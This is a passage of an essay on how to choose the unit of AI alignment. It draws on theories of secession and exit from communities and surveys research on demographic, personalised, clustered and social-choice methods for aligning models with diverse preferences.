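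This approach often favours existing states and communities, because people who have lived under shared institutions are more likely to trust each other. Critics object that it rewards historical accident. Miller answers that the reason for keeping a boundary is what the people inside it can now do together, however the boundary came about. The nuclear test is still an awkward case for this view, because Americans could trust one another completely and still vote to send the fallout to Mexico. Miller would say that they owe the Mexicans fair consideration but not a vote, and it is hard to see who would make the Americans give that consideration.

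His distinction between constituency, domain and scope is still the most useful part for model designers. The vegetarian society could invite the members who left to keep rating the assistant, or let it serve only those who stayed. It could also stop deciding about eggs as a group and leave the choice to each member. This last option might have prevented the split without requiring the society to agree on what counts as vegetarian.

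### Leaving with the territory

Miller allows that secession can sometimes produce better democracies, and other philosophers have argued about when a group has a right to secede. In *A Liberal Theory of Secession* (1984), Harry Beran argued that if the state rests on its members' consent, a majority in a region should be free to leave, with or without a grievance. He applied the same rule to minorities within the new state.

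When most of Ireland left the United Kingdom in 1922, six northern counties with an overall unionist majority stayed. Two of the six, Fermanagh and Tyrone, had nationalist majorities, but each contained districts that were mainly unionist. Beran tried to limit secession with conditions, for example that a seceding group must be large enough to run a state and must not leave a hole in the middle of the old one. These limits are sensible, but they make the right to secede depend on where people happen to live as well as on what they choose.

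Allen Buchanan replied in *Theories of Secession* (1997) that a group has a unilateral right to secede only as a remedy for serious injustice, such as violations of basic human rights or the earlier seizure of its territory. Much of his case was about incentives. If any region could leave when it wished, a government would have reason to deny regions their own institutions or keep them too poor to manage alone. Limiting the right to cases of injustice instead gives governments a reason to treat people well.

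The drawback of Buchanan's view is that it gives no unilateral right to secede to a peaceful people who simply want to govern themselves. In 1905, 368,208 Norwegians voted to end their union with Sweden and 184 voted against. Sweden agreed to the separation, and Buchanan's theory permits secession by agreement. If Sweden had refused, the theory would have required the Norwegians to show that they had suffered a serious wrong, and somebody would have had to judge whether they had.

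Everyone agrees that a vegetarian may resign from a society without a grievance, so for groups like this the dispute is about what the leavers may take. Beran's view is stronger when the assets are easy to copy. The old society loses no territory if the new one takes a copy of the model, so Beran's worries about borders largely disappear. Buchanan's view fits things that only one side can have, such as the name. The leavers should perhaps need a stronger reason to take the name, for instance that the society had broken its own rules to push them out.

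Even with copying, repeated splits make a group's preferences harder to measure, because each split leaves less data per group. If each person supplies one comparison, the typical error in measuring a preference held by 90 per cent of members is 3 percentage points for a society of a hundred and more than 9 for a society of ten.

### When freedom to leave is not enough

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas argued in *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992) that communities need no special rights and that their members' most important right is the freedom to leave. In his view, a community's authority rests on its members' acquiescence. As long as members are free to leave and there is a wider society they can join, outsiders should let the community live by its own rules, including rules that liberals dislike. Kukathas holds that people can be just as free to leave even when leaving means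 losing a great deal.

This would appeal to a provider that serves many communities, because it could let each group align its model as it liked, make sure anyone could switch to another, and avoid judging who was right about eggs or any other dispute. Kukathas also had a good reason to distrust the alternative, since a state with enough power to reform every minority could also use that power to crush one.

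Susan Moller Okin replied in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that the people a group treats worst are often the least able to leave it. In many traditional communities, girls receive less education than boys, marry younger, and learn from childhood that their place is to obey. Such a woman may have no income, and may lose her children and everyone she knows if she leaves. She also has less influence if she stays, because nobody takes her threat to leave seriously.

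Shared property can also make it harder to leave a group. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada refused a share of a Hutterite colony's assets to men whom the colony had expelled for joining another church. The men were free to live elsewhere, but because Hutterites own everything in common, they had to start with nothing after years of work for the colony.

Ayelet Shachar, in *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001), objected that the right to leave puts the whole burden on the person who has been wronged, who must give up either her community or her rights. She proposed dividing authority over a subject between the community and the state. A religious community might decide who counts as married, for example, while the state decides how a couple divides property after a divorce. Members could turn to the other authority if one failed them. This arrangement is complicated,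 and communities may resent the state's share, but it offers some protection to people who want to stay.

Okin's objection applies to community models wherever members can't easily choose another. A teenager at a strict religious school might have only the assistant that the school provides. If the developer trained it to follow the school's preferences in everything, it might steer her away from information about leaving without her knowing. Kukathas would probably tolerate that, since he did not require communities to prepare their members for life outside. A provider could follow Shachar and let the community decide how the assistant discusses its faith, while guaranteeing honest answers about health, the law and how to leave. That protects the teenager better than an option to switch models that she isn't allowed to use.

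### Who is speaking

All these arguments refer to what a group wants, owns or may do, a habit that Brubaker criticised as groupism. In *Ethnicity without Groups*, he distinguished a category, such as "Hungarian", from a group whose members recognise each other and act together. People in the same category may act as a group during a crisis but hardly do so a year later. The main participants in ethnic conflicts are usually organisations, such as parties, militias and churches, which claim to act for a much larger number of people. Their leaders often talk about the group as if it were already united because they hope to unite it.

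Brubaker's warning fits the Scottish case closely. Two organisations went to court, each claiming to be the Free Church. The commissioners who later divided the buildings counted only members of one organisation or the other. In the earlier example of a congregation of 300, this count left out the 60 who had died, moved away or stopped attending, although some may have stopped because they were tired of the quarrel.

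A provider has to deal with organisations to some extent, because legal and software arrangements both require a specific party to deal with. But it can check how many people an organisation represents and on which subjects. If only twenty of the thirty vegetarians who left the old society joined the new one, the other ten belong to neither. A provider that treated the two societies as joint successors to the original membership would give those ten no say over an assistant that their ratings had helped to train.

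## Choosing the unit: candidates, tests and methods

No organisation speaks for the ten vegetarians who left the old society without joining the new one, but a provider could still serve them. How it does so depends on the unit of alignment it chooses. It could follow the preferences of each person separately, or of everyone who shares a demographic label such as an age band. It could group people by how they rate answers, by the community they say they belong to, or by the country they live in. It could also treat the whole public as one group.

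A good unit should predict what its members want and supply enough data to learn from. It should also be split-invariant, meaning that dividing a group on paper changes nothing. Members should be able to correct it or leave it, and the provider needs to know who else will be affected. The table gives short answers, and those for communities and countries rest more on reasoning than on experiments.

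| Unit | Predicts preferences | Split-invariant | Correcting or leaving | Data | Who else bears the effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Well, given past ratings | Yes | Easy if the profile is visible | Little per person | People the user cooks for, writes to or decides about |
| Demographic label | Weakly for strangers | With equal weight per person | Hard | Plenty for large groups | People who fit no category |
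| Cluster from ratings | Well on the subjects rated | If raters and number of clusters stay fixed | Hard to see or contest | Less with each extra cluster | People who never rate |
| Self-declared community | Varies | With equal weight per person | Easy on paper, sometimes costly | Often little | Former members and neighbours |
| Country | Weakly on disputed subjects | With equal weight per person | Votes and courts; leaving is hard | Plenty | Foreigners |
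| Whole public | Weakly where people disagree | Yes | Hard | Most of all | Few outsiders, but many outvoted insiders |

### What a label predicts

Providers often know a user's age or gender before the user has rated anything, so demographic labels would be convenient if they predicted preferences. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using 147,297 ratings of short texts by 2,614 people, who judged how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive each text was. The researchers trained a small open model to predict each person's rating. One version received only the text. Others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, a number that identified the rater, or both.

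When the model already had other ratings by the same people, the four attributes improved its predictions, but the identifying number improved them much more. Adding the attributes to the number made almost no further difference. The number is arbitrary and only lets the model connect a person's new ratings with their old ones, so this result favours individual history over labels.

Neither the identifying number nor the attributes improved predictions for people the model had never seen. This was expected for the number, but it matters for the attributes because a provider would want labels for exactly these people. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the attributes had mainly improved predictions for raters whose combination of attributes was unique in the data. If only one rater is a 70-year-old woman with a doctorate, her attributes identify her just as a number would.

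Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) are more optimistic about labels in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*. Their model combined seven or eight attributes, including political ideology and sexuality, to predict who would call a text hateful or toxic. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.725 for hate speech and 0.645 for toxicity. A model that learned each rater separately, without attributes, scored 0.608 and 0.543.

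Part of this gap arises because the competitor was weak, as it often had to learn a person's habits from about twenty ratings or fewer. Nearly all of the 2,316 hate-speech raters also appeared in both the training and the test data. Seven attributes together can nearly identify someone, so the model may have benefited from the effect that Orlikowski and colleagues describe. The study gives good evidence that detailed attributes help with people in the training data who gave few ratings, but weaker evidence that they help with people the model hasn't seen.

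How much demographics help also depends on what people are rating. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that sends each judgement through different parts of its network, partly according to the rater's demographics. It outperformed the other models for every demographic group on a large set of toxicity ratings, where people disagreed a lot and age was a strong predictor. On ratings of conversation safety, where demographics had little influence, a model without this design did better. The toxicity result deserves some weight because only 40 per cent of raters overlapped between training and testing. But the model also learned about individual raters, so the improvement can't all be attributed to demographic labels.

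Labels might still explain disagreement between groups even if they are a poor guide to any one person's views. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) uses a measure of polarisation that is 0 when ratings gather around a single peak and approaches 1 as a second, separate peak nears the height of the first. Suppose sixty relaxed vegetarians all rate an egg recipe 5 and forty strict ones all rate it 1. The measure is 40 divided by 60, or 0.67. Within each camp it is 0, so the division into camps explains all the polarisation. Dividing the same people into tall and short would explain none of it if both groups held the same mix of views.

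Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos looked for unexplained polarisation in four sets of ratings by searching each comment's raters for a group of at least three whose ratings had a single peak. Some comments had no such group in the two sets with five or six raters per comment, but every comment had one in the two sets with seventy or more. This contrast is less informative than it seems, because among seventy people choosing from a few possible ratings, at least three are bound to agree and so form such a group.

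Their stricter test compares real groups with random groups of the same sizes. On that test, gender and race consistently explained some of the polarisation, and differences were larger between groups that were further apart, such as the irreligious and the very religious. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that reliable results require up to about twenty raters per comment, but many datasets have only three to five.

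All these studies concern judgements of texts, which may differ from preferences about an assistant's answers. Still, their results fit the earlier finding that groups based on people's own judgements predict their ratings far better than demographic groups of the same size. A provider could reasonably use gender or race to check whether its assistant serves some group badly, but it would be a mistake to use them to decide what a particular person wants to hear.

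### A model for each person

The evidence on prediction makes the individual an attractive unit. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for this choice and recommends treating disagreement between raters as information about the raters. A relaxed vegetarian with a personal assistant would get egg recipes whichever society she belonged to, even if both societies dissolved, because her assistant would not rely on a shared weight that a split could change.

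A large study also suggests that no short list of groups would be enough. PRISM (Kirk and colleagues, 2024) covered 1,500 participants from 75 countries and, according to *Hidden Consensus* (2026), showed that preferences about alignment are subjective and depend on context.

Developers can learn about individual users without asking who they are. One method, variational preference learning, condenses several of a user's earlier choices into a short list of numbers that represents the user's hidden type. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) explains that the reward model then uses this list to predict the user's next choice. Because a few choices fit several types, the method estimates a range of possible types as well as the most likely one, and it can pick the next question to narrow that range.

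SynthesizeMe is also the name of a different method, which does something similar in words. A language model proposes explanations for a user's past choices, turns them into a written persona, and adds the most informative past examples to the prompt. A user could read and correct such a persona, which is hardly possible with a list of numbers. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes a method that treats each person as a mixture of typical users. A vegetarian who belonged to both societies could then count as 70 per cent relaxed and 30 per cent strict.

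A personal model is limited by the amount of data each user provides. Suppose a user prefers the permissive answer 70 per cent of the time. After twenty comparisons on that one question, the estimate will typically be off by about 10 percentage points, and few people will answer twenty comparisons about eggs. Methods that infer a user's type avoid this problem by using data from similar users, so even a personal model depends on some idea of which people are alike.

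PRISM found that preferences depend on context, which also supports Harry and Feng's case against fixed personal profiles. Personalisation can also do harm even when it works, since people in the experiments on flattery liked chatbots that made their opinions more extreme.

Fitting a model more closely to its user also does nothing for other people. Suppose a cook dislikes long recipes, and his assistant learns to leave out nut warnings. A guest with a nut allergy never rated the assistant's recipes, so the cook's profile doesn't include her interests. The provider would need a rule about warnings that doesn't depend on the cook's taste, and someone other than the cook would have to set it.

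### Clusters found in the ratings

Clusters are another middle ground between one model for everyone and one for each person, which is how *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) justifies them. The method in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) is similar to the one that Chakraborty and colleagues used to find groups. It assigns person $i$ to the cluster whose reward model best predicts that person's choices:

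$$\hat f(i) = \arg\max_{k} \sum_{j} \log P_k(c_{ij}),$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the person's $j$-th choice and $P_k$ is the probability that cluster $k$'s reward model gives to that choice.

The formula sorts people much more accurately when each person makes more choices. With one comparison from each vegetarian, it puts one relaxed member in ten into the strict cluster, because relaxed members choose the strict answer that often. With three comparisons, it misplaces about 3 per cent, and with five, fewer than 1 per cent.

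Clusters are robust to the kind of split that reversed the pooled assistant's answer about eggs. With two clusters, the first thirty resignations would have shrunk the relaxed cluster from sixty people to thirty, but the remaining thirty would still have made the same choices, so their version of the assistant would have kept permitting eggs. A division on paper doesn't change the clusters, as long as the number of clusters stays the same.

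A split over a new subject is harder to handle. Suppose the vegetarians start arguing about honey, and most new comparisons are about it. If the developer still asks for two clusters, refitting may divide people by their views on honey, so that each cluster includes both people who are relaxed about eggs and people who are strict about them. A relaxed member's assistant could become less likely to suggest an omelette, although she has said nothing new about eggs. Four clusters would separate people by their views on both subjects but leave about half as much data for each cluster. *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025) treats the number of clusters as unknown too, so the developer doesn't have to guess it, but this doesn't create more data.

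Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show that adding clusters can make preference estimates worse. They had GPT-4o mini simulate 200 people, based on long interviews with actual Americans, and gave the training program five choices from each of 4,000 draws from this panel. Two clusters gave a better estimate of the panel's average preferences than pooling everyone, but the estimate got worse with three or five. The smaller samples may explain this, or the algorithm may have found a poor set of clusters. The test measured how well clusters recover the average, so it can't show whether three clusters would have served their own members better.

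*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) objects more generally that clustering usually assumes stable, coherent groups, while people's preferences may be fluid. It proposes a collection of reward models whose disagreement on each pair of answers matches the raters' disagreement, without clusters or labels. If 60 per cent of raters prefer a permissive answer, 60 per cent of the reward models score it higher. This preserves the range of opinion, but the developer still has to decide which reward model to apply when a particular user asks about eggs.

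Members also find it hard to contest their assignment to a cluster, because the cluster has no name and they may not know it exists. Someone can more easily tell a provider that she is no longer a Methodist than that she doesn't belong in cluster 4. A provider could help by telling people when refitting has moved them to a different cluster and showing them a few answers that changed as a result.

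### Communities, countries and the whole public

People choose to join a self-declared community. They know roughly what they are getting from its name, and they can leave without an algorithm having to reclassify them. But joining a forum is weak evidence of a person's preferences on most subjects, as the wide disagreement within Reddit communities showed, and a new community has little data. Self-declared communities suit subjects on which members want to follow the group. A relaxed vegetarian might want her vegetarian society's assistant to apply the society's rules when she plans a society dinner and her own when she cooks at home.

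Most people don't choose their country and can't easily leave it, but it has courts, elections and public rules that they can challenge. It can also protect people who never use the assistant, for example by requiring warnings about nuts. A country is therefore better suited to setting limits on what all assistants may do than to deciding which recipes its residents like. If a worldwide provider gave every country equal weight, countries would gain influence by dividing, as the vegetarian societies did.

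Treating the whole public as the unit avoids the need for a list of groups and provides the most data. But *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that developers can't learn the public's average reward from anonymous pooled comparisons. In an example from Aouad and colleagues, 70 per cent of people value an answer 1 point above its alternative and 30 per cent value it 3 points below. The average is −0.2, so the alternative is better overall. But the standard formula predicts that the answer will win 53 per cent of comparisons, so training will favour it. If the minority's dislike grows to 100 points, the average falls to −29.3, and the answer still wins 51 per cent.

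Their remedy, the sign estimator, trains the reward model to agree with as many choices as possible rather than to match how often each answer wins. They prove that this recovers the average ranking if people's preferences are spread symmetrically around the average. In their simulation, it reduced disagreement with the true average from about 12 to 8 per cent of pairs. It would not help in the example, because the answer still has a majority. Preferences are similarly lopsided when a small group has a severe allergy, so the method is least reliable where a minority has the most to lose.

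### Any hundred people who agree

Some methods guarantee representation to every sufficiently large coalition, whether or not it has a name. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to a slate, or short list, of statements that represents a population's opinions. With $n$ people and $k$ statements, each statement should represent $n/k$ people, so ten statements for 1,000 vegetarians should represent 100 people each.

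Their condition, balanced justified representation, requires a way of matching 100 people to each statement that leaves no group $S$ with a good complaint. A complaint is good if some possible statement $\alpha$ and some level of satisfaction $\theta$ meet all three of these conditions:

$$|S| \ge \frac{n}{k}, \qquad u_i(\alpha) \ge \theta \;\text{ and }\; u_i(\omega(i)) < \theta \quad \text{for every } i \in S.$$

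Here $u_i$ is how well a statement captures person $i$'s view, and $\omega(i)$ is the statement matched to that person. So if any 100 people would all rate the same statement "excellent", at least one of them must be matched to a statement he or she rates that highly.

The requirement of one person in a hundred is stronger than it sounds because it applies to every possible hundred. Suppose 600 people would all rate the same statement "excellent". If 100 of them had worse statements, those 100 would have a good complaint, so at most 99 can have worse ones. At least 501 therefore need statements they rate "excellent", which takes at least six statements because each represents only 100 people. By the same reasoning, a group of 200 needs at least two. If the 600 are divided on paper into three groups of 200, each group can claim two statements, and the total is still six. The condition is split-invariant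 because it doesn't use a list of groups.

A program builds the slate by finding the statement that 100 of the remaining people would like best, judged by the least satisfied of the 100. It adds that statement, removes those people and repeats the process. Participants can't rate every possible statement, so a language model writes candidates and predicts each person's ratings. The proof assumes that the model does both perfectly. In tests, GPT-4o's predictions correctly ordered 87 per cent of pairs of unequal ratings.

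Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion. A hundred US residents described their views in detail, and the program produced five statements. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned twenty of them to each statement to maximize the average rating. Fifty-four people said their assigned statement captured their view "exceptionally" and 30 said "excellently", while one rated it below "well".

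The result is impressive, but the language model may account for most of it. When the researchers gave GPT-4o everyone's responses and asked it for five statements, 78 people chose one of the top two ratings, compared with 84 for the full method. The researchers also looked for coalitions that would prefer a statement from the other slate. The largest had five members for the full method's slate and nine for the simple method's, and it would have taken twenty to violate the condition. That check covered only five alternatives for each slate. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest a stronger check, in which participants vote on each other's statements and adopt the slate only if no coalition has a good complaint.

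The slate also shows that a country is a poor unit on a subject like abortion, because no single statement could have represented all five groups well. Three of the statements supported abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal access in cases of special hardship.

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, extended the method to allow for language model errors and to limit the slate's total length instead of the number of statements. They explain why the matching has to be balanced. If nine people hold one view and one holds the opposite, a slate with one statement for each view includes everybody but makes opinion look evenly divided. Their condition would give the majority's view nine tenths of the space. An assistant that lists both sides of every dispute at equal length creates the same false impression.

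Equal space matters less when people only need to find something they like. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) examines public rankings of language models, which usually come from the same formula as a reward model. Suppose 60 per cent of users rank six models from A to F and 40 per cent rank them in the opposite order. The standard method puts A, B and C on top, so a user from the minority who tries those three will find only models they dislike.

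Haghtalab and colleagues instead ask for local stability, which means that no more than $1/k$ of users prefer any single model outside the top $k$ to every model in it. In the example, 40 per cent prefer F to all of the top three, which is above the limit of a third, so the ranking fails. Putting F in the top three would satisfy the minority, and the 60 per cent would need only one place for their favourite. This is a weaker guarantee than six statements for 600 people, but it seems enough for a list from which each user picks one model.

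Pooled comparisons don't always reveal people's favourites, so the method needs several comparisons from each person. In a simulation based on ratings from LMArena, a popular site for comparing models, the standard ranking broke the rule for some top-four and top-five lists, while both new methods satisfied it at every list length. Haghtalab and colleagues can prove only a much weaker result. Their bound on the share of dissatisfied users is above 100 per cent for a single list of ten, so for now the support for the method comes from the simulations.

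### One policy for overlapping groups

An assistant can answer different users differently, unlike a slate, which is the same for every reader. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) presents a method for this called groupwise learning from human feedback, or GLHF. The developer lists the groups in advance, and they may overlap. GLHF then trains one policy that gives each user a random mix of answers, which depends on the user's groups.

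The guarantee compares this policy with what each group could have had on its own. For group $k$, imagine the fixed mix of answers that would suit its members best on average if the developer knew exactly how much they valued each answer. The group's distortion is

$$D_k = \frac{\text{average value of the group's best fixed mix}}{\text{average value of what its members get}}.$$

A distortion of 1 means members do as well as they would under that mix, and 1.25 means they get 80 per cent of its value. Distortion can fall below 1 because the policy can treat different members differently.

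During training, the program keeps a mix of answers and a weight for each group. When a user arrives, it blends the mixes of the groups that include the user, giving more influence to those with larger weights. It shows the user two answers and records which one the user prefers. It moves those groups' mixes towards the preferred answer and increases the weight of any group whose mix would have done better than the blend. The finished policy averages the blends from every round of training. A single comparison from someone who belongs to both vegetarian societies therefore helps to train both groups' mixes.

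Training separate models for every combination of memberships would avoid the blending, but six overlapping groups can produce 64 combinations, and many of them would contain almost nobody. With GLHF, once there are enough comparisons, every listed group's distortion is at most

$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{b}+1}{e^{b}-1},$$

where $b$ measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. The limit is 1.08 when $b$ is 1, 1.31 when it is 2 and 2.07 when it is 4. It gets worse as people become more reliable because mistakes carry information. People who care only slightly about a difference often choose the "wrong" answer, while people who never do so look the same whether they care slightly or a great deal. For a group whose members nearly all share a favourite answer, the guarantee is much better and approaches 1.

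The guarantee can require a great many comparisons. Its error shrinks with the square root of the number of users in the group, so a group with 2 per cent of users has an error about five and a half times that of a group with 60 per cent. One example has a single question with four possible answers, six groups and the other settings of the main experiment. For a group that makes up a tenth of users, the formula then requires nearly two million users to ensure, with 95 per cent confidence, that no fixed mix would beat the policy by more than about 55 to 45.

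The method did far better than this in practice. Brodkey and colleagues used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, turned each person's ratings into a single comparison, and set aside some people's ratings to measure the results. They checked six groups: everyone together, and groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The table shows the average distortion for the group that did worst.

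| Method | Worst-group distortion |
|---|---|
| GLHF with six groups | 1.08 |
| GLHF with everyone as one group | 1.25 |
| Standard method for the whole population | 1.28 |
| Equal chance of each coffee | 1.12 |

Under GLHF, the worst-off group got about 93 per cent of the value of its best fixed mix, compared with 78 per cent under the standard method. But serving coffees at random gave 89 per cent, so much of the gain came from avoiding the harm that the two whole-population methods did to some groups. Those two methods raised the average but left several groups worse off than random service would have.

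The main experiment also assumed that people always choose the coffee they rated higher, and in that case the theorem gives no limit. With more realistic mistakes ($b$ = 4), the result was similar, at 1.09 compared with 1.27. Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups by judgement after looking at some of the data, so other groups might have gained less.

In a second experiment, a language model played people with different backgrounds and rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" GLHF scored 1.07 and the standard method 1.36. Random service did badly there, at 1.74, partly because two of the six answers were wrong. Neither experiment trained an assistant to write its own answers, and a real assistant would face many more questions than anyone could compare this way.

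GLHF suits a community that has split, because the developer doesn't have to choose between the old group and its successors. The list could include the two vegetarian societies and a third group of everyone who belonged before the split. The ten people who joined neither society would then belong to at least one group with a guarantee. But that guarantee covers the average of all the old members, so the model could still serve the ten badly. Listing them separately would hardly help, since ten people supply too few comparisons.

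In the earlier calculation, lengthening the list from six groups to 600 raises the error for a group of the same size by only about 40 per cent. The policy may change slightly when the list does, so the method isn't strictly split-invariant. But large groups have much less reason to register extra societies than under equal weight per society, because the method can give one group better answers without giving another group worse ones.

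### Small groups, missing groups and shared rules

Both kinds of guarantee can still leave small groups without a statement. With ten statements for 1,000 people, the twenty vegetarians with a nut allergy are too few to claim one. They would need a slate of fifty, which few people would read. A group can also fall below the threshold when its members begin to disagree. For example, 150 people who share a view can claim a statement, even if they divide on paper into two societies of 75. But if the two societies come to want different statements, neither is large enough to claim one.

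GLHF has no fixed threshold, but someone has to list the groups, and the provider must know each user's memberships both in training and in use. That brings back the boundary problem and the risks of recording who belongs to which group. A provider could let any few hundred users add a group, since each addition takes few extra resources. But people who don't know that they share a problem won't ask for a group. Coalition methods can find such people without a list, but only from opinions they have already expressed.

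The hardest cases are decisions that must be the same for everyone. With one statement to choose, $n/k$ equals $n$, so a coalition must include the whole population to claim anything. GLHF also loses its advantage. If two equal groups want opposite answers and everyone must get the same mix, the lowest distortion a developer can achieve for the worse-off group is 2, whereas separate answers would give both groups a distortion of 1.

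When some shared decisions come in a series, a community can divide them among its groups. If the vegetarians plan ten dinners together, the relaxed members could choose six menus and the strict members four. Nut warnings can't be divided this way, because a guest with an allergy needs one at every dinner, including those planned by people who have never met her.
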